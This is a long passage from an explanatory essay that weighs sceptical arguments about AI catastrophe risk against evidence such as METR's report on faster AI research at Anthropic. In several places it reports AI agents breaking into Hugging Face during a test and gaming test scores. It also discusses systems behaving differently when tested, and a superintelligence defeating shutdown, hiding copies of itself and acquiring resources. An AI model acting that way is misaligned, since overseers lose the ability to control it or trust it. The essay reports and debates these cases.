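Besides his reply about what the passengers will breathe, Russell rejects the second premise. He argues that when to start work on a problem depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives, as it would with an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. If he is right, Ng's argument holds only if the danger is further away than the time needed to prepare for it.

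### A normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave a much fuller version of the distance argument in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and the slow process of people and organisations learning to use those products. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their factories around many small motors and changed how people worked in them. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They expect it to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and airlines want proof that a system works.

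Slow adoption would also give some protection against machines with the wrong goals. An employer usually trusts a system with important work only after it has done less important work well. A machine that would turn the world into paperclips would probably have failed at simpler tasks, such as ordering office supplies, long before anyone gave it a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, since a very capable system can do little harm if its operators give it few permissions. They want governments to make society more resilient, so that it can absorb failures, rather than take drastic measures against a superintelligence that may never come.

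This is the best argument that advanced AI is far off, because it would hold even if AI research sped up. But it is mostly about how quickly customers adopt AI, and the most capable systems start work inside the companies that build them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any hospital or bank had adopted them. A company can also use a new model for its own research as soon as the model is ready, without a regulator's approval. And a system that recognises when people are testing it might handle the office supplies perfectly but behave differently when given more important work.

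Narayanan and Kapoor explained in a September 2025 guide to their essay that "normal" did not mean mundane or harmless. In November, they wrote an essay with Daniel Kokotajlo and other creators of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people. Both sides agreed that alignment was unsolved, that governments should watch for secret runaway AI progress, and that a sufficiently strong form of advanced AI would not be a normal technology if it came soon. So Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance depends on such AI not being close.

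### Sixty years without an explosion

Other sceptics argue that the predicted dangers have not appeared. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, compared the classic argument for catastrophe with the evidence available in November 2025. Sixty years after I. J. Good described a machine that builds ever better successors, nobody had observed such a machine, one with strategic awareness of its own, or misalignment that developers could not correct. El Louadi concluded that their absence for so long, despite enormous investment, should make us doubt that a catastrophe is near.

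Missing evidence counts against a theory only if the theory predicts that we should have seen the evidence by now. Suppose a reader thought there was a 20 per cent chance that Good was right. If Good's theory had implied an even chance of seeing self-improving machines by 2025, their absence should lower that to 11 per cent. But his theory is about machines that are better than people at designing machines, and nobody had built one. If it implied only a 5 per cent chance of seeing self-improving machines by 2025, the reader's estimate should fall only to about 19 per cent. Russell came across a cruder version of El Louadi's argument, which was that machines have never killed millions of people and therefore never will.

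Events contradicted some of El Louadi's claims within a year. He wrote that AI progress showed none of the acceleration that self-improvement would cause, and that it came entirely from the resources people put in. In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. He also argued that models were too eager to please to fit the theory of machines that pursue their own ends. Then OpenAI's agents, which were misaligned though not superintelligent, broke into Hugging Face. Mother Jones cites the break-in as an example of AI systems putting a good test score ahead of what their designers wanted.

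His evidence of diminishing returns was weak from the start. He pointed out that yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so a model that has gone from 60 to 90 can't gain another 30 points, however much it improves.

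Other claims still stand. Nobody has publicly shown a system that keeps improving itself without human help, and nobody has shown misalignment that cannot be corrected. El Louadi also wrote that no model had ever produced a new design for AI systems. Outsiders can no longer check this easily because AI companies keep so much of their research secret.

### How fast AI is improving

METR usually measures AI progress by the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length was about three and a half hours for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview the next spring. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

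METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most important evidence against the argument that the risks are far off. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen key staff. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's other estimates, which vary widely.

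| Basis of METR's estimate | Speed of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The lowest of these estimates would mean that little had changed. METR says the 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent doubling is measurement error.

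METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, mainly by assisting researchers rather than working alone. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). But people judge their own productivity gains badly. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

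A twelvefold gain in productivity could be consistent with a doubling in the rate of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the project, starts from the fact that models improve through more computing power and better methods. If each normally supplies half of the progress and computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Better methods need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, tripling the output through work alone takes nine (3²) times as much work. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times as much work, which she raises to about ten because researchers make the easy discoveries first.

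That is close to what the staff reported, but Cotra stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. If we start from METR's estimate of 1.4 instead, the same assumptions give only about three times as much work.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

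Critics also question METR's independence. It takes no payment from AI companies, but it needs their permission to see anything. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered one of the report's co-authors a job during the project, which the researcher declined. Still, the findings don't look like something Anthropic dictated. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that in August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, the company put the figure just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher.

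McCandlish's reason is plausible, since a list of what works would help competitors. But it would also be a convenient reason if the evidence were weak, and readers can't tell which is true. On the published evidence alone, progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, but a doubling is far from certain.

Later in November, OpenAI published richer data on its own research and found only a small increase in the rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's. Its staff still found AI very useful, and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day.

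*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's test results with figures from real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the task lengths that people extrapolate from METR's tests were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as those Google found. A model expected to handle a 33-hour task would therefore handle a task of about one hour at OpenAI.

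If that gap stayed the same, real work would still reach the forecast level, but about 20 months late, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at four months each. But Naam also found that the gap was growing, because task lengths at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the tests will be a poor guide to when AI can do a researcher's job. This is now the best evidence that advanced AI is further away than the tests suggest, though it covers only a few months.

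### From next year to mid-century

Cotra thinks that simply extrapolating METR's finding leads to superintelligence within a year. Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion (rapid, runaway AI progress) in 2027. Paul Christiano, by then on OpenAI's board, saw "a reasonable chance" that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones, which collected these forecasts, notes that most people who fear such disasters expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

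A short timeline like Cotra's assumes that each gain in AI capability speeds up the next. If AI doubles in capability in 12 months, and the better AI makes the next doubling take six months and the one after that three, all the doublings together will fit into 24 months. No real process can continue like that forever, but AI could improve a great deal before it stopped. If new ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, each doubling will instead take longer than the last. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) therefore treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow.

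METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), METR's researchers hadn't initially expected much acceleration.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates. In spring 2026 its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, and its median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate forecasts) expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100. The panel also uses a demanding definition, under which an AI system has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

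In 2026 the institute also found that its median expert's forecasts looked substantially too cautious in light of recent test results. In a tournament it ran in 2022, both experts and superforecasters thought it very unlikely that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but two companies' systems did. Forecasters who underestimate test results may underestimate everything else too. But Naam's figures suggest that AI performance on tests is ahead of its performance in real work, so a panel could be wrong about the tests and still be roughly right about 2050.

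The premise that advanced AI is far off is nonetheless much weaker than it was when Ng talked about Mars. It may still be true, but nobody can assume it when informed people's forecasts range from next year to mid-century.

### What fast progress leaves open

Faster progress doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. The chance of an AI catastrophe by some date is the chance that advanced AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it arrives. A sceptic who gave a 20 per cent chance of arrival by 2040 and a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe after that would put the risk at 0.4 per cent. If METR's report persuaded her that arrival was 90 per cent likely, her estimate would rise to 1.8 per cent, still far below what Christiano fears. She might also raise the 2 per cent, because developers would have less time to make the systems safe, but that would be a separate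 argument.

METR also assesses the speed of AI progress separately from its danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for fast progress.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, to find out why people disagree so much about the danger. The worried participants were experts in the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. After about two months of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other. The worried group gave a median chance of 20 per cent that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 per cent.

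Both groups thought that very powerful AI would probably exist by 2100, so they weren't mainly disagreeing about how far off it was. The institute asked them to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

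The sceptics and the worried group disagreed much less about the long run. The institute asked them how likely AI was to cause severe harm within the next thousand years, counting extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics said 30 per cent and the worried group said 40 per cent. The sceptics seem to have expected slower change and more time for people to adapt. With only 22 participants the exact figures mean little, but the study makes it doubtful that faster progress alone will persuade a committed sceptic. Whether faster progress should persuade them depends on how easily people could stop an AI system that went wrong.

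### Switching it off

According to Russell, the most common reply from AI researchers is that "we can always just switch it off". Computers need electricity, and people control the supply. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice that an AI was trying to wipe them out and then turn off the computers. Switching off a system works only if somebody notices the danger in time, can reach every copy, and is willing to lose whatever depends on it.

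Russell answers that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of the off switch and taken steps to protect itself. He compares planning to switch the machine off to planning to beat AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares.

LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker reply that machines will have no drive to survive or dominate unless we build one in, because humans got theirs from evolution, which AI systems never went through. Russell accepts that a machine needs no built-in drive, but thinks almost any goal would give it a reason to preserve itself.

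In an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, identified a weakness in one common form of Russell's argument. This form holds that most possible goals would lead a machine to do harm, so the machine we build probably will. But most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, and engineers still close the windows. To predict what a system will be like, we have to look at the process that produces it. It is sensible to hope that developers will train AI systems to accept being switched off, but they can't yet reliably tell what a trained system is aiming at, whereas engineers can see whether a window is open.

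With today's systems, noticing a problem may be harder than stopping it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, but OpenAI says it didn't discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them. Schmidt was right that people could stop such a system, but wrong to assume that they would see what was happening in time. He has since changed his mind about the danger, though he worries more about people misusing AI.

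### Checkpoints

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more careful version of the argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down. Since people could step in at each of these checkpoints, the argument goes, they can prevent the catastrophe.

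Pinker's argument relies only on the earliest checkpoint, the decision whether to build the system. If someone imagines a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody can tamper with, his advice is "don't build one". Sridhar and her co-authors rely more on the later checkpoints in their sceptical essay. They argue that a superintelligence would need people to provide its electricity and chips, just as we need plants to produce oxygen, so it would try to keep us alive.

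Swoboda and colleagues think checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists are nearly worthless. By definition, such a machine would be better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, so it could acquire resources, break into weapons systems and hide copies of itself in many places. Power grids and banks might also come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would do great damage. The plant comparison is reassuring only while we are as hard to replace as oxygen, and it doesn't show why the machine would let us run our own affairs.

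They see more promise in the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build one, and then agree not to. New abilities often surprise developers, who understand little of how their models work. Companies also have a commercial reason to play down a danger. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and no leading company joined. (One of the paper's authors works there.)

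The argument also doesn't show that people will use their chances to act, which they can do only if they recognize the danger. Still, much of Swoboda and colleagues' case depends on the definition of superintelligence. Companies will probably first build many systems that are dangerous but still beatable, and even the later checkpoints could work against those. OpenAI's pauses in training in 2026 show that a company can stop at a checkpoint, at least for a while.

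Pinker has also argued that advanced societies have a culture of safety that will deal with serious risks from AI, so there is no need to draw attention to them. Russell replies that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out what could go wrong. It is odd to rely on that culture while objecting to the warnings it depends on.

### Safer jets

LeCun has the most hopeful account of how people would keep control. In 2024, he compared worrying about controlling superhuman AI to demanding in 1925 that engineers work out how to control airliners that cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the turbojet was invented. Engineers did so later, through decades of careful refinement and without any magic formula. Littman's remark about airbags and cars is similar, but LeCun adds that safety usually comes from gradual refinement after a technology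 is invented.

Jets did become safer through refinement, but that refinement included crashes. In 1954, two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air and killed everyone on board. Investigators recovered wreckage from the sea, tested another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and traced the failure to metal fatigue, which made later aircraft safer. Learning from accidents in this way works when an accident is small enough for society to survive and investigators can find its cause.

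Garfinkel gives a reason to think AI could develop in the same way. If progress is gradual, people will see minor versions of a safety problem before extreme ones, because systems will fail in less destructive ways before anyone gives them enough power to destroy the world. He adds that seeing a problem coming doesn't guarantee a response, as climate change shows. The break-in at Hugging Face fits his prediction, since it revealed a fault while the damage was still limited. It would be less useful as a warning if later systems learned to hide the same fault.

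LeCun's comparison also depends on AI developers having decades to make their systems safe. Jet engineers had years between generations of airliner to find out why the last one had failed, but Anthropic finished training three new internal models between July and October 2026.

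## Arguments that the alarm is false, self-serving or a distraction

Critics can also question the alarm itself without discussing the technology. Some point out that people have predicted the end of the world many times. Others argue that those who give the warnings profit from them, or that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI already does. Commentators used all three arguments within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026.

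### The replies to Jacob Coxon

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

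Both men were talking about future systems. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Hubinger added that current models pose no threat of extinction. Coxon told CNN that the worst these models could do was perhaps hack into something and damage infrastructure.

Among conservative outlets, Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) placed the warning in a long line of failed predictions, and The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria everyone else loses* (2026) treated it as a pitch for government regulation. On the left, Richard Seymour called such warnings a sales pitch in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes left-leaning critics "reflexively" refusing to believe Coxon, and warns that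 this response fits their assumptions too easily. Conservatives who distrust regulators and socialists who distrust corporations can therefore dismiss the same warning for nearly opposite reasons.

Other critics thought the warning drew attention to the wrong problem. The science writer Philip Ball made this case in the British weekly The New World, as did a Liberal Currents magazine article that Arc Digital summarised. "p(Doom) Is Stupid", in the Breakthrough Journal, an American publication that favours technological progress, made the same case. P(doom) is shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

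Few of these critics thought Coxon was lying. Seymour didn't doubt his good faith or Hubinger's, and neither did Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, defended Coxon against what he called character assassination from the right. But Marcus (2026) also argued, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, that Coxon can tell us what his colleagues at two AI companies believe, but lacks the special knowledge of war or disease he would need to say how an AI system could kill everyone. Ball complained that interviewers never asked Hubinger how he had arrived at his 10 per cent.

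That complaint is fair, but it also applies to low estimates. An interviewer who asks Hubinger to justify his 10 per cent should ask the same of a sceptic who says 0.1 per cent.

### Doom has been predicted before

Issues & Insights compared Coxon's words with three earlier warnings. In 1970 the biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death over the next ten years. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter said the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. The editorial attributes the third warning, a 2018 claim about climate change, to the activist Greta Thunberg. The editorial board wrote that it would have worried about AI if it had not heard countless such predictions before.

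One argument uses a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. Many people have predicted that technology would destroy civilisation, and all of them have been wrong so far, so people who predict that AI will do so are probably wrong too. This is a reasonable starting point and requires no knowledge of AI.

The result depends on which cases we count as similar. One standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance that the next prediction will come true as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of past predictions and *s* is the number that came true. For the more than 200 predicted ends of the world that the Just Tech essay mentions, the formula gives about 1 in 200. But many of those predictions came from people interpreting scripture. If we count only technologies that some of their own leading developers feared could wipe out humanity,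 there might be three, and the formula would give 1 in 5, but it gives no way to decide which list AI belongs on.

A base rate is also only the first step. Someone who starts with a 1 in 200 chance that the danger is real, and then finds evidence that is 20 times more likely if it is real than if it isn't, should raise their estimate to about 9 per cent. So a sceptic who relies on the base rate still has to look at the evidence about AI, if only to show that it is weak.

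Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes the case from history more carefully than most. It dates the first widely popular fear that technology would end civilisation to the years after the First World War. The early Industrial Revolution produced no such fear, and when nineteenth-century intellectuals worried that coal would run out, the public took almost no notice. After 1918, thinkers across the West expected ever more powerful weapons to destroy civilisation. Fears of nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming followed. The essay suggests that people want more predictions of disaster than there are disasters to predict, but it accepts that readers should judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

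The first example on that list shows why. The people who feared that another war would end civilisation were wrong about that, but they were right that weapons would become more destructive, and some of them foresaw the bombing of cities. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, so it would be odd to call their warning a false alarm.

Some of the other failures on the critics' lists were conditional warnings. Carter said that the world could use up its proven reserves if demand kept growing at 5 per cent a year, but demand did not keep growing that fast. Proven reserves are only the oil that companies have found and can profitably extract, so they grow when companies explore or when prices rise. The Hinternet's *On Doomerism* describes Thunberg's statement as a retweet, which her opponents read as giving humanity until 2023 to solve the problem. In either version, five years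 was the time left to act, so people still being alive in 2023 doesn't refute the warning. Ehrlich, however, said the famine would happen, so his forecast clearly failed.

Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so anyone who looks back will find that every such prediction has failed. Our survival is some evidence that the danger hasn't been very high many times over, but it doesn't help much in telling a small danger from none. If the chance of a large nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since 1945, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be about 45 per cent. The absence of such a war is therefore unsurprising whether there was no danger or enough that any sane government would work hard to reduce it.

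### When a forecast counts as wrong

Hubinger said "more than 10 per cent". If he is right and the true figure is a little above 10, there is nearly a nine in ten chance that nothing of the kind will happen and that commentators in 2036 will add him to the list of failed prophets. Almost any outcome is consistent with a forecast like his, so making one carries little risk of being proved wrong. A long record of such forecasts would be easier to test. If experts had given 10 per cent warnings about 20 separate dangers and none had come true, they would either have been somewhat unlucky (the chance is about 12 per cent) or have set their estimates too high.

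The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the RAND Corporation, as saying that these statements are "better understood as prophecies" than as forecasts. His reason is that each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. He is right that nobody can test the whole sequence, but people can test parts of it, such as whether a system cheats or tries to escape when its developers give it the chance.

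Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander have been arguing about the risk of extinction from AI since the autumn. Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has put that risk between one in five and one in three. He challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake, but Pinker declined because he thinks competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030, under the heading "Really? Really?" He adds that 2027, the year its creators considered most likely when they published the scenario, was only six weeks away.

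The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, but, as Pinker acknowledges, they thought there was at least an even chance that events would take longer. If 2027 passes without dramatic progress, readers should trust them somewhat less, but that would be far from a refutation. The heading is less persuasive, because the scenario could be wrong in its details and still be right about the danger.

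### The millennium bug

A disaster that people prevent looks much like one that was never coming. The usual example is Y2K, the millennium bug. For decades, programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power stations and hospitals might fail. The American government estimated the cost of repairs at about $100 billion in the United States alone. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

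The calm New Year was almost no evidence that experts had exaggerated the Y2K bug, though many people concluded that they had. Suppose someone beforehand thought it equally likely that the bug would cause serious damage if left alone or that it was mostly harmless. If repairs had a 90 per cent chance of preventing the damage, a calm New Year should lower their estimate that the bug was serious only from 50 to 47 per cent, because they should have expected calm in both cases.

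Places that made few Y2K repairs are more informative about how serious the bug was. The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the repair money was wasted, because countries and organisations that did little beforehand had hardly any more trouble than those that spent heavily. If a serious bug had, say, only a 20 per cent chance of leaving an unrepaired country unharmed, then a calm New Year in such a country should lower a person's estimate that the bug was serious from 50 to 17 per cent.

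Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries ran software American companies had already corrected, had fewer critical computer systems and, if they started late, could copy methods others had worked out. Some programs did fail. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, a program miscalculated ages after the New Year and gave more than 150 pregnant women a wrong estimate of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. That shows the fault was real, but not that fixing it had to cost $100 billion. Organisations could perhaps have repaired minor systems only when they broke.

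Y2K shows that when people act on a warning and nothing bad happens, the outcome can't settle who was right. It therefore doesn't vindicate everyone who gives a warning. If the coming years pass safely, some people will plausibly argue that safety work prevented a catastrophe, and others that there was nothing to prevent.

Y2K also differs from AI in a way that favours the sceptics. Engineers knew the cause and date of the danger, and they could set a computer's clock forward to 2000 and watch it fail. No comparable test exists for what a superintelligent system would do.

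### The price of a false alarm

It can be right to respond to alarms even when most of them are false, as people do with smoke detectors. A precaution that would fully prevent a loss 100 times its cost is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 1 per cent. If the precaution has only an even chance of working, the threshold is 2 per cent. Anyone using the base-rate argument to justify doing nothing would have to show that the chance of an AI catastrophe is below some such threshold, which is much harder than showing that a catastrophe is unlikely.

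But alarms do harm beyond the burden of the precautions. People who hear many false ones stop listening. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) describes a worse harm, which is violence. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect had earlier told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. Such attacks are a reason to word warnings carefully and to condemn violence. They have no bearing on whether the warnings are true, and staying silent about a real danger would do more harm.

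### Who profits from fear?

Lee Vinsel, of Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's exaggerated claims and so helps to spread them. Seymour applies the term to AI, arguing that a machine that could wipe out humanity must be extraordinarily powerful, so warning about it also advertises it to investors. Marcus thinks a decade of such talk has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, and writes that investors put in billions more with every new warning.

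Critics have wondered how companies can sincerely warn about the dangers of a product they are selling. In an interview in CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), Marcus asked why people who believed in the danger were working on AI at all. Jacobin gives their answer: if careful people don't build it, reckless people will. Coxon described Anthropic in much the same way. This reasoning serves the company's interests well, but a frightened person could sincerely believe it, so continuing to build AI doesn't prove that the fear is fake.

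There is little evidence that warnings about AI attract investment. Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other material) rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But they found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed both investors and the people who worry about AI. Investors need to believe that AI will be profitable, and a risk of human extinction doesn't make profits more likely.

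Two other facts don't fit the sales theory well. In 2024, former OpenAI insiders complained to American regulators that the company's agreements with employees discouraged them from reporting safety risks. A company that profits from alarm would presumably have let them talk. And in September 2026, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale warned of "existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that investors can't later sue them for hiding something. That gives Anthropic a selfish reason to include the warning, but the reason is legal protection rather than advertising.

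Another version of the argument is that large companies may welcome regulation because it keeps out start-ups, which can't afford the same lawyers and safety tests. Townhall's *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (2026) raises the possibility of a "government-built monopoly". Regulation does keep out competitors in other industries, but the effect depends on how legislators write the rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risk that applied only to the largest models. It would have burdened the biggest companies and spared nearly all of their smaller competitors, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it ignored smaller models.

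### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

If the warnings came mainly from a profit motive, people with no stake in AI companies should warn less often. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had no AI company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. Jacob Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He therefore gained nothing from a rise in the company's value.

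Coxon's critics disputed his standing instead. Tenbarge (2026) writes in *I don't believe AI will kill us all* that he had reportedly been at Anthropic for about six weeks, or at most a few months. The subtitle refers to a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Marcus calls some of the claims about Coxon's time there lies, and says he spent about three years in total at the two companies. Even if Coxon had been at Anthropic for only six weeks, that would be a poor objection, since he was describing what he had heard at both companies.

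People who raise the alarm can also have interests outside the AI companies. Townhall reports that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a programme funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It also says that the network around Moskovitz plans to spend more than $1 billion on AI safety, policy and advocacy in 2026, and that two of the journalists behind a TIME cover story on the dangers of AI have ties to a fellowship in that network. Townhall is a partisan site and takes part of this from a social media post. It concedes that none of this makes the concerns unfounded.

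Money on that scale could shape a public debate, and journalists should disclose who pays them. It is less clear that the money changes what people believe. A donor who fears AI will naturally support people who already share his fear, so the payments would look the same whether or not they changed anyone's mind. Coxon also spent the years after his scholarship helping to build the technology, which would be odd if the money had bought his opinion.

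Critics can find a self-serving motive whether an AI company speaks about risk or stays silent. If it warns of extinction, they can call the warning an advertisement. If it asks for a slowdown, they can say it wants to save money, a suspicion the Breakthrough Journal reports. If it says nothing, they can accuse it of hiding the danger. A theory of motives that fits all three cases can't help us decide which warnings to believe.

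### Who profits from calm?

Companies also have an interest in playing the danger down. In a 2018 paper, "Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool", Seth Baum examined whether companies might use doubt about AI risk as tobacco companies had used doubt about the harm of smoking. He thought most of the doubt was honest then. But he saw great potential for abuse, because large companies could have a strong profit motive to avoid regulation and the subject is so uncertain that they could easily find real sceptics to quote.

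Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. (A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.) Meta set up political committees of its own. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action (a different organisation from the London pollster Public First), which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* (2026) notes that viral videos about the dangers of AI could cause trouble for the super PACs that oppose restrictions.

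In these early figures, about five times as much industry money went to supporting light rules as to opposing them. Later donations may have changed that ratio, and the comparison leaves out Moskovitz's network, which funds much besides politics. Someone can also take AI risk seriously and still think a particular bill is bad. But the spending makes it hard to argue that the industry as a whole profits from alarm. Within about a year of each other, Brockman backed a campaign for light regulation while his company's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should slow down.

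Anyone who discounts warnings because companies might gain from them should therefore discount reassurance too.

### The appeal of the apocalypse

Some critics explain the alarm by psychology or culture instead of money. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) traces it to the rationalist community, a movement devoted to clear thinking, many of whose members gathered around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. Duncan thinks the community developed salvation stories of its own, and that its history of abuse matters now that former members are asking for public trust. Arc Digital's summary of the Liberal Currents article also compares the movement's certainty to religion. Blaze Media's *The doomer delusion* (2026) describes being a doomer as an identity that people adopt with pride. The Hinternet suggests that doom is a general mood of our time, directed at climate change and then at AI.

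A community's history of abuse is a good reason not to put it in charge of anything, but a weaker reason to reject its argument, which Turing and Wiener made decades before the community existed.

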